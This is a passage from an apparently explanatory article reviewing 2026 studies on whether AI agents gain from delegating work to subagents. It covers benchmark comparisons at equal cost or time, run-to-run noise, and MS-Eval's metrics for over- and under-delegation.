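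Anthropic also reported that, in its usage data, an agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat. If the two handle similar questions, a multi-agent run uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in scores. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on a problem.

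So the 90.2% gain could come from dividing the work or from doing more of it. The BrowseComp figures don't show which, because a single agent with more tokens might not have used them well. The blogger jimichanga (2026) points out in *多代理（multi-agent）分工* that outsiders can't rerun the test because it is internal.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To measure what delegation contributes, a tester should change only whether the agent may delegate. The model, harness, tools, instructions and budget should stay the same, because a change in any of them can have a larger effect than the subagents do. In *Do More Agents Help?* (June 2026), Fu, Fang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, file reading and other tools. Their single agent answered 37.6% correctly. A Claude Code workflow with subagents, also running GPT-4.1, answered 66.7% correctly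 with about a ninth of the tokens. But Claude Code's runtime and execution limits also differed, so Fu and colleagues don't attribute the gain to subagents.

A prompt that turns on delegation often contains other good advice, which is easy to overlook in a comparison. If it includes advice to divide a program into modules and test each one, the single agent should get the same advice. Scoring rules can also favour one side. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (August 2026) compared teams of one, two and three agents on 15 tests. One and two agents passed at similar rates, and single agents used up to 10,000 fewer tokens per test. However, single agents more often failed a check on their method, because they completed the task without calling the expected tool or dividing the work in the expected way.

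The budget is the hardest thing to hold fixed because it can mean time, money, tokens or steps. Equal time favours parallel agents, which can do more work in an hour. In *Agensh* (September 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol passed 19.3% of the tests on five demanding tasks with one agent and 28.8% with 128 agents. Both had six hours, so the large team could work for up to 768 agent-hours and the single agent for six. This comparison shows what more money can buy in the same time, but not whether dividing a fixed sum among agents helps.

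Equal step limits have a similar problem. Fu and colleagues limited each run of their basic agent to 15 steps, plus ten for a search helper, but a multi-agent workflow could run that agent as many times as its design required. One workflow used 4.3 times as many tokens as the single agent.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, a November 2026 study, found a way around choosing one kind of budget. They saved the agents' work every five minutes, scored every saved version, and priced every request to a model. This let them compare the same runs at any time or cost. These are the average scores of GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 tasks from NL2Repo, the library-writing benchmark from the previous section:

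| Point of comparison | Single agent | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 minutes | 16.9% | 47.2% |
| After 20 minutes | 64.6% | 70.1% |
| At the end of the run | 67.7% | 70.6% |
| After spending $3 | 67.1% | 31.5% |

Depending on the row, the subagents are 30 points ahead or 36 points behind.

### Random coding tasks

Lyu and colleagues also drew 30 random tasks from ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds an existing program from its documentation. Unlike in NL2Repo, the agent gets a working copy of the original, called the reference program, and can run it on any input to compare results. Both benchmarks score the finished code by the share of tests it passes. The agent can't see these tests, so it has to decide for itself when it has finished.

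In one setup, the agent worked alone. In the other, an extra sentence in the prompt allowed it to delegate independent parts of the task "when useful" and left the number of subagents and the division of work to the agent. Both setups ran in Codex 0.147 and ended when the agent declared the task complete, or after four hours at most. The subagents in this table used the same model as the orchestrator:

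| Benchmark | Model | Single agent | With subagents | Gain in points | Cost compared with single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo | GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 2.9 | 3.8 times |
| ProgramBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 1.2 | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench | GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 1.5 | 3.1 times |
| ProgramBench | GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 4.7 | 2.6 times |

At equal cost, the single agent was level or ahead on both benchmarks. On ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone had passed 67.6% of the tests after spending $3. With subagents, it had passed none for the same money, because the tests run the whole program and the orchestrator had not yet connected the parts. The subagents took the lead only after spending about four times what the single agent spent on average. By then, most single agents had stopped and Lyu and colleagues carried their final scores forward,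 so we can't tell from these runs what a single agent would have done with the extra money.

Cheaper subagents didn't help. GPT-5.6 Luna costs about a twentieth as much per token as Sol, but with Luna subagents, the Sol orchestrator scored 2.4 points below the single agent on NL2Repo and 2.2 points below it on ProgramBench. It also cost more, at $5.12 versus $3.02 on NL2Repo and $6.08 versus $5.69 on ProgramBench. The Luna subagents ran at a lower reasoning level than Sol, which may explain part of the loss.

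The orchestrator, GPT-5.6 Sol, wasn't very selective about when to delegate. The prompt left the decision open, but it delegated in every run and started a median of 7 to 10 subagents, depending on the benchmark and the subagents' model. On the easy and medium ProgramBench tasks, the median gain was only 1.7 points. For a user who cares about cost, it probably over-delegated in many of those runs.

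Claude Opus 5.5 was more selective when Lyu and colleagues gave it the same permission in Claude Code. Out of ten random ProgramBench tasks, it started 4 to 13 subagents on four tasks and at most two on the other six. Delegation raised the score by 12.6 to 18.6 points on three of those four tasks, at 2.6 to 5.2 times the cost. On the fourth, both setups scored above 99%. On the other six, the two setups scored within two points of each other. On NL2Repo, however, Opus 5.5 delegated on all ten tasks and gained nothing. Each result comes from a single run.

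### How much scores vary between runs

Single runs are weak evidence because agents work differently each time. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the ProgramBench runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, several times the average gain from subagents. On 10 of the 30 tasks, the setup that scored higher in the first comparison scored lower in the second.

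Averaging over tasks reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. If scores vary roughly normally, an average difference of 7 points between reruns implies a standard deviation of about 6 points for a single run. The average gain over 30 tasks then has a standard error of one to two points from rerun noise alone, so the 1.2-point gain with GPT-5.6 Sol could be chance. The evidence for a small gain is that all four comparisons in the table show one.

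A single task can also account for much of the average gain. With GPT-6.1 Sol on ProgramBench, 2.5 points of the 4.7-point average gain came from a task called hush, where the single agent scored 13.0% and the orchestrator with subagents scored 87.7%. The median gain per task was 1.5 points.

By the same estimate, a tester would need about 34 runs of each setup to distinguish a three-point gain from noise on a single task, with a margin of two standard errors. At the average ProgramBench prices for GPT-5.6 Sol, testing one delegation decision this way would cost around $800.

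### When a single agent stops too early

On ProgramBench, subagents helped more on hard tasks, possibly because a single agent doesn't check its work enough before stopping. One hard task is to rebuild Atlas, a tool for managing database schemas. GPT-5.6 Sol working alone stopped when 47% of the hidden tests passed, but it reached 77% with subagents. Lyu and colleagues read 17 single-agent runs on seven hard tasks, and in every one the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. These checks could be very narrow. For example, on skeema, another database tool, the agent's tests never connected to a database.

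To find out whether more checking would be enough, Lyu and colleagues gave the single agent a short extra instruction, which they call the probe sentence. It told the agent to try every command and option of the reference program before writing any code, record the results, and check all of them before finishing. On atlas, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 75% without any subagents. The table covers 16 hard tasks, with gains over the single agent in points:

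| Model | Single agent | Subagents, mean gain (median) | Probe sentence, mean gain (median) | Extra cost, subagents | Extra cost, probe sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 8.8 (4.9) | 6.7 (1.3) | 275% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 6.0 (6.7) | 0.8 (2.5) | 291% | 5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 2.8 (3.1) | −1.5 (−0.8) | 176% | −9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the probe sentence produced about three quarters of the mean gain that subagents did, for less than a fifth of the extra cost. The medians are less impressive, so the sentence probably helped a lot on a few tasks, such as atlas, and little on most.

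It is too early to conclude that newer models need subagents less. The average gain from subagents on these 16 tasks shrank from 8.8 to 6.0 to 2.8 points over three models, and Lyu and colleagues argue that this is because newer models check their own work for longer. GPT-6.1 Sol working alone did run for 67 minutes on average, compared with 32 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it reached 88% on atlas. But the median gain doesn't fall steadily. Ten of the 16 tasks also belong to the random sample, where the median gain on hard tasks rose from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points over the same three models.

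The amount of checking doesn't fully explain the gains either. Lyu and colleagues counted how often each setup ran both programs on the same input. Subagents raised the median count from about 15 to only 17 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the largest average gain, and from 19 to 56 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the smallest. The count doesn't show which parts of the program the agent checked, and that may matter more.

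The probe sentence also didn't help in every case. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped just as early in dsh, DeepSeek's open-source harness, and adding the sentence there didn't raise its score. On four hard NL2Repo tasks, where no reference program exists, Lyu and colleagues instead told the agent to check every example in the specification, and its score fell on all four. Opus 5.5 did benefit on atlas. Working alone in Claude Code, it stopped after an hour at 81.7%, but it reached 91.5% with the probe sentence and 91.1% when told to keep working for four hours.

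### When neither side may stop

If early stopping were the whole explanation, subagents would have no advantage once both sides had to keep working. Lyu and colleagues tested this on three hard ProgramBench tasks: delta, a viewer for comparing files; lightningcss, which compresses web style sheets; and solar, a compiler for the Solidity language. Whenever an agent stopped, a message asked it to continue. Single agents had up to 20 hours, and orchestrators with subagents usually had four, because they spent money much faster. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the runs ended as follows:

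| Task | Single agent | With subagents | Lead with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| delta | 20 hours, $260 | 8.5 hours, $1,201 | +16.2 points |
| lightningcss | 18.2 hours, $435 | 4 hours, $269 | +0.6 points |
| solar | 8.4 hours, $128 | 4 hours, $73 | −20.4 points |

The runs in each row differ widely in cost, but comparing them at equal cost doesn't change the overall result. Subagents clearly won on delta with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. The difference on lightningcss was within the noise, and subagents lost on solar.

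The win on delta comes from one run per setup, and the prompts also differed. The orchestrator was told to use up to 20 subagents aggressively, give each its own module, and have each test its work. When Lyu and colleagues gave a single agent the same advice about modules and testing, it closed at most a quarter of the gap at four hours.

Part of the advantage may come from fresh context. In a long conversation, the single agent tended to keep editing the same code with little improvement. To test this, Lyu and colleagues took the single agent's code after 8 to 12 hours and had two agents continue from it. One resumed the old conversation, while the other started a new conversation every three hours with only the existing code and notes. The agent with the new conversations was ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons, across three tasks and two models.

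But it finished clearly higher in only one of the six, on delta with GPT-6.1 Sol. There, the resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, and still passed the same tests six hours later. The fresh agents reread the manual, tried a wider range of options, and gained 10 to 20 tests within half an hour. Runs with subagents that started from the same code improved sooner, but not by more for the same money. This fits Anchan and Sen's argument that a single agent can get much of the benefit of delegation by clearing its context.

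Lyu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol did better on delta with subagents because the code was more modular. Fresh context doesn't explain the result, since the fresh and resumed single agents finished close together. The single agent wrote all 7,728 lines in one file, while the orchestrator and its subagents wrote 22 files, the largest of which held 12% of the code. Dividing a program this way can make it easier to change one part without disturbing the rest. But the evidence is only a correlation, and on lightningcss, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone finished level with the subagents even though it also put everything in one file.

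Dividing the work can also create new faults. On solar, the orchestrator added an error check that rejected any string followed by a line break, although every import line in a Solidity program has one. It then ran 27 checks of its own, all on one-line programs, and missed the problem. Most of the tests the subagent setup lost had never passed, so this mistake explains only part of the deficit.

Lyu and colleagues also had agents write an interpreter for the Lua language. The orchestrator wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to a part of the core that tracks function calls, and no agent had the job of providing it. Of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed, 69 depended on that access.

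In the Claude Code harness, however, Opus 5.5 did better on Solar with subagents, finishing at 91.5% compared with 81.3% alone, but using them cost about 1.6 times as much.

### Comparisons beyond coding

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, first published in December 2025 and revised in 2026, compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs. One had an orchestrator that gave work to subagents and checked what came back. In another, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. The third had them debate, and the fourth combined an orchestrator with messages between subagents. The models were eight or nine members of the GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Claude Sonnet families, depending on the benchmark. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's score:

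| Benchmark | Work | Single agent | Orchestrator with subagents | Best multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −3.1% | −2.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
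| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −39.1% |

Averaged over all benchmarks and multi-agent designs, the change was −0.3%. Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified had only 20 tasks per combination of model and design, so each result on them has a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

Kim and colleagues state that they matched the designs on total budget, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Their other measurements are hard to reconcile with this. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and the orchestrator design took 27.7. The two had almost the same overall success rate, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per token. Perhaps every design had the same limit but some used more of it. If so, the multi-agent losses are worse than they look, and part of the Finance-Agent gain may come from using more tokens.

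Fu and colleagues measured token use directly but didn't equalize it. They ran GPT-4.1 three times on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks of maths, reading, general reasoning, programming and following instructions:

| Workflow | Correct | Tokens compared with single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 1 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 times |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 times |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 times |
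| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 times |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 times |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 times |

Only EvoAgent, which revises its agents' prompts as it works, beat the single agent overall. About two thirds of its net gain came from BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The three lowest-scoring workflows used less than half as many tokens as the single agent, so they might have done better with an equal budget. Lower token use does not explain why ChatEval and LLM-Debate also failed to beat the single agent.

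ChatEval shows how a team of agents can lose a correct answer. Fu and colleagues checked 371 school maths questions on which they could read the first expert agent's initial answer. In 36 cases, that answer was right but ChatEval's final answer was wrong. ChatEval corrected a wrong initial answer only six times. However, on IFEval, which tests whether a response follows detailed instructions, ChatEval scored 85.3% and the single agent 63.1%.

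The ranking changed again on GAIA. Jarvis, in which a controller plans the work and hands parts of it to other agents, answered 46.7% of the questions correctly. The single agent answered 37.6% and used more tokens. But when Qwen3-32B replaced GPT-4.1, Jarvis scored 26.1% and the single agent 30.9%, and the other five workflows also scored lower than the single agent. Each result comes from a single run. The single agent could also call a search helper on GAIA, so it could delegate some of its work too.

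These designs all fixed in advance whether to delegate, but their results can still help identify the tasks on which an orchestrator should delegate.

### Which tasks gain from subagents

The clearest difference between the tasks where subagents helped and those where they hurt is whether the parts of the task are independent. In Finance-Agent, one subagent can study news and regulation, another a company's official filings, and a third its operations, without waiting for each other. In PlanCraft, a single agent making a diorite wall looks up the recipe, moves the material into place and crafts the wall. In the orchestrator design, one agent handled the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. The first two added nothing, because looking up a recipe takes a single step and every agent can already see the inventory.

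A task's difficulty alone doesn't predict whether subagents will help. Kim and colleagues rated Finance-Agent and PlanCraft almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Finance-Agent had the largest gain and PlanCraft the largest loss. SAIGE's results also varied by type of task, with gains on research and everyday tasks but not on coding.

Dividing a coding task into smaller pieces can make the pieces depend on one another more. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, a May 2026 paper on teams of coding agents, attributes this to agents having to change the same interfaces, read the same files and make compatible design choices. Its system, STORM, catches conflicts whenever an agent writes to a file instead of leaving them until the end. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores on a library-building benchmark rose as the maximum team size grew from two to eight agents,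 and cost rose in proportion. Better tools for combining work can therefore make some tasks worth dividing, if the user is willing to pay the higher cost.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule held in 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark they checked on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But the statistical term that produces the threshold lost significance when they accounted for the data coming from only six benchmarks. Chance may also contribute, because a lucky single-agent score is both more likely to exceed 45% and harder to beat. A low single-agent score doesn't guarantee a gain either, since the orchestrator had a 19.2% loss on Terminal-Bench.

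Kim and colleagues also conclude that coordination overhead hurts performance most on tasks with many tools. The raw scores provide little support for this. WorkBench had the most tools, 16, and its single-agent and multi-agent scores were nearly even, while Terminal-Bench had only two tools.

Larger tasks can leave more for a team to do, but adding agents helps only up to a point. *MECoBench* (June 2026), a benchmark for agents that act in simulated physical environments, gave teams of one to five agents a fixed budget of steps. Performance generally rose at first and then fell as the team grew. Teams held up better than single agents when the environment contained more objects.

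On a tight budget, coordination can make agents fail at work they are capable of doing. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (October 2026) tested agents on airline, retail and telecom customer service. In one setting, the pass rate of multi-agent systems was 30.5 percentage points lower than that of single agents, averaged over 13 combinations of model and domain. About three quarters of the loss came from conversations that ran out of budget before the agents had finished. Across all combinations, the multi-agent system had a higher pass rate than the single agent in 43 of 650 task comparisons, the same in 277 and lower in 330.

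## How can a test show that an agent delegated too much or too little?

The comparisons so far measure the average effect of subagents over many tasks. To call a single decision over-delegation or under-delegation, a tester also needs a standard for what the agent should have done on that task. This standard can come from an expert's plan, from paired runs with and without subagents, or from the structure of the task. *MS-Eval*, which appeared in October 2026, relies on expert plans, and its results also give some evidence of whether those plans were right.

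### Three standards for a right decision

An expert can read a task in advance and write down which parts to delegate, if any. The tester then compares each run with this plan. The comparison can expose a bad decision in a run that happened to end well. *AgentLens* (2026), a method for scoring how coding agents work, is meant to solve this "lucky pass" problem. But *DynSTEER* (2026), another paper on scoring agents' steps, warns that matching runs to a single reference path penalizes legitimate alternatives.

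A judge can avoid some of this by looking for defects in a plan rather than differences from the reference. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) counts a plan as wrong only if it has a fault such as a missing prerequisite or circular reasoning. Human annotators marked 54 plans as correct but different from the reference, and Gemini 3 Pro, the judge, agreed on 50.

Testers can use paired runs to measure whether delegation helped, instead of relying on an expert's opinion. They run the same task with delegation forbidden and with delegation required, then compare the results. Ordinary logs can't provide this comparison. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) explains that once an agent has spawned a subagent, nobody observes what would have happened if it hadn't.

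*Search Wisely* (2025) describes a way to test a similar decision, whether to search the web, by checking what the model would have answered without searching. The experimenters gave the same model everything it had seen just before a search and told it to answer from its own knowledge. If this answer was equivalent to the one it gave after searching, the search was unnecessary. A tester could do the same for delegation by rewinding a run to just before the agent spawned a subagent and blocking the spawn tool. The right decision would then depend on the model, just as a search is unnecessary only for a model that already knows the answer.

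*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) has the largest set of paired runs. Six models each did five reviews of file collections that contained planted defects, running each one 20 times with subagents required and 20 times with subagents prohibited, for 1,200 runs in total. Requiring subagents raised the share of runs in which the agents read at least part of every file, in both the Claude and the GPT models. The averages are fairly reliable, but each model did each review only 20 times per condition, so chance alone could shift the difference in that share by about 30 percentage points for a single model and review.

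A poor result with required subagents may also mean only that the agent divided the work badly. One task in *Singularity-Bench* (2026) was to run a model's inference server efficiently. Neither GPT-6.1 Sol nor Claude Opus 5.5 started a subagent when the prompt only allowed it, so the experimenters required at least five subagent tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol kept all the GPU work for itself and gave its 18 subagents individual components to tune, which led to patches on the existing design instead of a new one. Much of the subagents' work never reached the server. Opus 5.5 let its subagents test their work on the hardware. A paired run therefore measures how one model delegates, which may be far from the best way to do it.

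The ground truth from Yuan and colleagues is also a matter of judgment, although it is based on the structure of the task, which seems more objective. In their theory, the bridges follow from which steps depend on which, but in practice they annotated the bridges by meaning after the runs had finished. Their ground truth also covers only one particular route through the task.

Testers can avoid annotation by building tasks whose best solution they can compute. Every task in *DetourBench* (2026) has an exact minimum number of actions, and the benchmark compares successful runs with that minimum. A delegation benchmark could similarly compare an agent's division of work with the most efficient one. Testers would also need to set values for the overhead of a handoff and the model's error rate in a long context, which the task doesn't determine. The minimum also assumes full information, which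 an agent rarely has when it decides whether to delegate.

### How MS-Eval labels its tasks

Ding, Wang and colleagues built *MS-Eval*, a set of 166 office tasks in areas such as course management, online shops, stock data and academic papers. They wrote a plan for each task based on its description, tools and expected deliverables. The plans aim to run as much as possible in parallel and to keep exploratory work out of the orchestrator's context. They marked 89 tasks as needing delegation and 77 as ones the orchestrator could do efficiently alone.

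In one task, a PhD student wants a spreadsheet and a slide deck comparing five papers on language models. The plan uses nine subagents in three waves, and the subagents in each wave run at the same time. In the first wave, one subagent reads an online guide to writing surveys and another looks for suitable papers. The orchestrator picks five papers, and in the second wave five subagents read one each. The orchestrator then works out the categories and statistics, and in the third wave two subagents write the spreadsheet and the slides.

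Plans average 8.6 subagents for tasks that need them only for reading and 2.3 for tasks that need them only for writing. The difference reflects how much easier it is to divide reading than editing. The remaining 44 of the 89 tasks need subagents for both, and their plans average 7.1 subagents in about two waves.

The agents ran in Kimi-Code, Moonshot AI's open-source harness. The baseline was a single agent with the same task and basic tools. Every agent, including each subagent, had a 128,000-token context window and a limit of 100 steps.

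### The formulas

The under-delegation rate (UDR) is the share of the 89 "need" tasks on which the orchestrator didn't delegate. The over-delegation rate (ODR) is the share of the 77 "no-need" tasks on which it did:

$$\text{UDR} = \frac{|D_{\text{need}} \setminus D_{\text{del}}|}{|D_{\text{need}}|} \qquad \text{ODR} = \frac{|D_{\text{no-need}} \cap D_{\text{del}}|}{|D_{\text{no-need}}|}$$

D_del is the set of tasks on which the orchestrator started at least one subagent other than a planner. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did not delegate on 15 of the 89 need tasks, a UDR of 16.8%, and delegated on 44 of the 77 no-need tasks, an ODR of 57.1%. Its D_del therefore contains 118 tasks, made up of the other 74 need tasks and the 44 no-need tasks.

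These rates cover only the decision whether to delegate. To score what the orchestrator delegated, Ding and colleagues had another model label each subagent's work by function, such as searching papers or writing a spreadsheet. Subagents in the same wave that work on the same subtask count as one unit. The score then pairs the units in the run with the units in the plan:

$$P = \frac{\sum_t m_t}{\sum_t |E_t|} \qquad R = \frac{\sum_t m_t}{\sum_t |G_t|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

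For task t, E_t is the set of units the orchestrator delegated, G_t is the set of units in the plan, and m_t is the number of matches between them. Hit precision P is the share of delegated units that were in the plan, and hit recall R is the share of planned units that the orchestrator delegated.

Suppose the plan for the thirty contracts has one unit for reading them and one for writing the table. If an orchestrator delegates reading the contracts and emailing the user, but writes the table itself, one of its two delegated subtasks matches the plan, and one of the plan's two units is matched, so P, R and F₁ are all 50%. The score is the same whether three subagents or thirty do the reading subtask, so it is little help in judging whether the orchestrator chose a sensible number of subagents.

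The remaining metrics compare the results with those of the single agent. They cover success, cost and critical steps, which count only the slowest subagent in each wave. The utilities for success (p), steps (e) and cost (c) are

$$U_p = \frac{p_{\text{sub}}}{p_{\text{sub}}+p_{\text{single}}} \qquad U_e = \frac{e_{\text{single}}}{e_{\text{sub}}+e_{\text{single}}} \qquad U_c = \frac{c_{\text{single}}}{c_{\text{sub}}+c_{\text{single}}}$$

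A utility of 50% means the two setups are equal, and a higher figure favours subagents. All three cover only the tasks on which the orchestrator delegated, and the figures for steps and cost only those it also solved. The MSQ index multiplies the average utility by the match with the plan:

$$\text{MSQ} = F_1 \cdot \frac{U_p + U_e + U_c}{3}$$

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an F₁ of 47.4% and utilities of 50.4%, 48.0% and 33.1%, which average 43.8%. Its MSQ is 0.474 × 0.438, or 20.8%. An orchestrator that followed every plan exactly and matched the single agent on success, steps and cost would score only 50%.

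The tables below convert the step and cost utilities to ratios, which are easier to read. For example, a cost utility of 33.1% means that runs with subagents cost about twice as much as single-agent runs (0.669 / 0.331).

### Four prompts for the same model

Ding and colleagues first tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash with four prompts. "General" offers a planner, a read-only explorer and a coder that can write files. "Specialist" keeps the planner but replaces the other two with six specialists, such as a literature researcher and an office report builder. "Plan first" offers the general subagents but forces the orchestrator to call the planner first. "Oracle" uses the general prompt and adds the expert's plan to the task.

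| Prompt | Missed (of 89) | Needless (of 77) | Match with plan (F₁) | Success utility | Steps vs single agent | Cost vs single agent | MSQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 47 | 7 | 27.1% | 48.7% | 1.04 times | 2.2 times | 11.6% |
| Specialist | 15 | 44 | 47.4% | 50.4% | 1.08 times | 2.0 times | 20.8% |
| Plan first | 14 | 47 | 44.1% | 48.0% | 1.38 times | 2.4 times | 17.6% |
| Oracle | 2 | 1 | 92.5% | 49.6% | 0.87 times | 3.2 times | 39.1% |

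On the same tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash appears to delegate too little with the general prompt and too much with the specialist prompt. An under-delegation or over-delegation rate therefore describes a model and a prompt together.

The specialist prompt has the highest MSQ of the three prompts that don't reveal the plan, and Ding and colleagues recommend it. But the general prompt led to more correct decisions about whether to delegate. Its decisions matched the labels on 112 of 166 tasks, compared with 107 for the specialist prompt. The specialist prompt has a higher MSQ mainly because its hit recall is 56.2%, compared with 18.8% for the general prompt.

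The examples in the prompts may also encourage delegation. All four in the general prompt and all seven in the specialist prompt end with the orchestrator launching a subagent, even for a single calendar entry and a notification email, although the instructions tell it to handle single-step work itself.

The instructions and the labels also use different rules for delegation. In a literature review task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used five subagents to read about five topics, as planned, and a sixth to write the report, which the plan left to the orchestrator. Writing the report took many steps and produced a file that could be checked on its own, so the prompt's rule allowed a subagent, but Ding and colleagues classed the sixth subagent as unnecessary delegation. That subagent took 70 steps, and the run was much longer than the single agent's, at 97 critical steps compared with 51.

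### Eight models with the specialist prompt

Ding and colleagues then ran eight models with the specialist prompt. The change in success covers all 166 tasks, while the step and cost figures again cover only tasks that the model delegated and solved:

| Model | Missed (of 89) | Needless (of 77) | Match with plan (F₁) | Change in success | Steps vs single agent | Cost vs single agent | MSQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
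| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 50 | 51.1% | +4.2 points | 0.90 times | 1.5 times | 24.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 14 | 46 | 47.6% | +10.2 points | 1.00 times | 1.6 times | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15 | 44 | 47.4% | 0.0 points | 1.08 times | 2.0 times | 20.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 45 | 13 | 34.1% | +10.2 points | 0.99 times | 0.96 times | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 24 | 39 | 37.0% | +1.2 points | 0.85 times | 2.1 times | 16.9% |
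| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 72 | 41.0% | −21.7 points | 1.27 times | 2.6 times | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35 | 23 | 31.4% | −4.2 points | 1.14 times | 1.9 times | 13.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 71 | 7 | 15.5% | +3.6 points | 1.34 times | 1.7 times | 6.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest under-delegation rate, at 7.8%, but only because it delegated on nearly every task. It started subagents on 92.1% of the need tasks and 93.5% of the no-need tasks, so its decisions were unrelated to the labels. MiniMax-M3 delegated too little, with an under-delegation rate of 79.7%. An agent that always delegated would match the labels on 89 of the 166 tasks, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol (87) and MiniMax-M3 (88).

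The other six models agreed with the labels on 103 to 108 tasks. GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and Claude Sonnet 5 all reached 108 but made very different kinds of errors. GLM-5.3 delegated needlessly in 50 of its 58 errors, while Kimi-K3 worked alone when it should have delegated in 45 of its 58. The rates of needless and missed delegation therefore need to be read together.

*DelegationBench* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different decision, when to stop and ask the user before acting. A model could match the human labels on many scenarios while following a policy that ignored what had changed from one scenario to the next. The scores also depended on how the experimenters asked the question.

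Ding and colleagues conclude that delegation helps most open models and hurts closed ones, but the success rates support this less clearly than the ranking suggests. If permission to delegate made no difference, a task whose result changed would be equally likely to go from failed to solved as from solved to failed. When allowed to delegate, Kimi-K3 solved 26 tasks that it had failed as a single agent and failed 9 that it had solved. Qwen-3.8-Max gained 20 and lost 3, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 9 and lost 45. These three differences are too large to attribute to chance. The differences for the other five models could be due to chance, including GLM-5.3's 16 gained and 9 lost, and Claude Sonnet 5's 15 gained and 22 lost.

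The closed models' losses may also be specific to this setup. They ran in Kimi-Code rather than in the harnesses that OpenAI and Anthropic built for their own models. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran at medium reasoning effort and Claude Sonnet 5 at an adaptive setting, while Kimi-K3 and both GLM models ran at maximum.

### What helped and what hurt

Ding and colleagues also compared the specialist setup with the single agent task by task. Eight models and 166 tasks give 1,328 pairs:

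| Result | Pairs | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Only the setup with subagents succeeded | 130 | Benefit |
| Both succeeded, and it took fewer steps or cost less | 495 | Benefit |
| Only the single agent succeeded | 124 | Harm |
| Both succeeded, but it cost more and saved no steps | 349 | Harm |
| Both failed | 230 | Harm |

Across the eight models combined, the single agents solved 968 tasks and the orchestrators solved 974, so allowing subagents made almost no difference to the total.

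In 305 of the 625 beneficial cases, the case study attributes the benefit to the orchestrator working alone. Ding and colleagues suggest that the delegation prompt sometimes leads to a better single-agent solution. Random variation between runs could also explain these benefits. Two runs of the same agent rarely cost exactly the same, and when both runs succeed, a saving in either cost or steps is enough to count as a benefit. The orchestrator also worked alone in 254 of the harmful cases, and two identical setups could easily produce this 55% to 45% split. A second run of the single agent would have shown how many such benefits arise by chance.

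The classification isn't exact either. For GLM-5.3, 46 cases are labeled as runs without subagents, but according to the delegation counts, it worked alone on only 35 tasks.

The clearer benefits came from keeping material out of the orchestrator's context and from working in parallel. In some cases both setups succeeded, but the one with subagents was cheaper or shorter. Ding and colleagues credit cleaner context for 148 of these cases and parallel work for another 88. They also credit parallel work for 41 of the 130 rescued tasks. In one course management task, a subagent of GLM-5.3 handled a series of errors from the note-taking service Notion, so the error messages never entered the orchestrator's context.

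Some of the rescues depended on the step limit. On one task with stock and course data, Kimi-K3 working alone hit the limit of 100 steps and failed, but with subagents it finished in 67 critical steps. Each subagent has its own 100 steps, so the team could do more total work than the single agent. A higher limit for the single agent might have removed this advantage.

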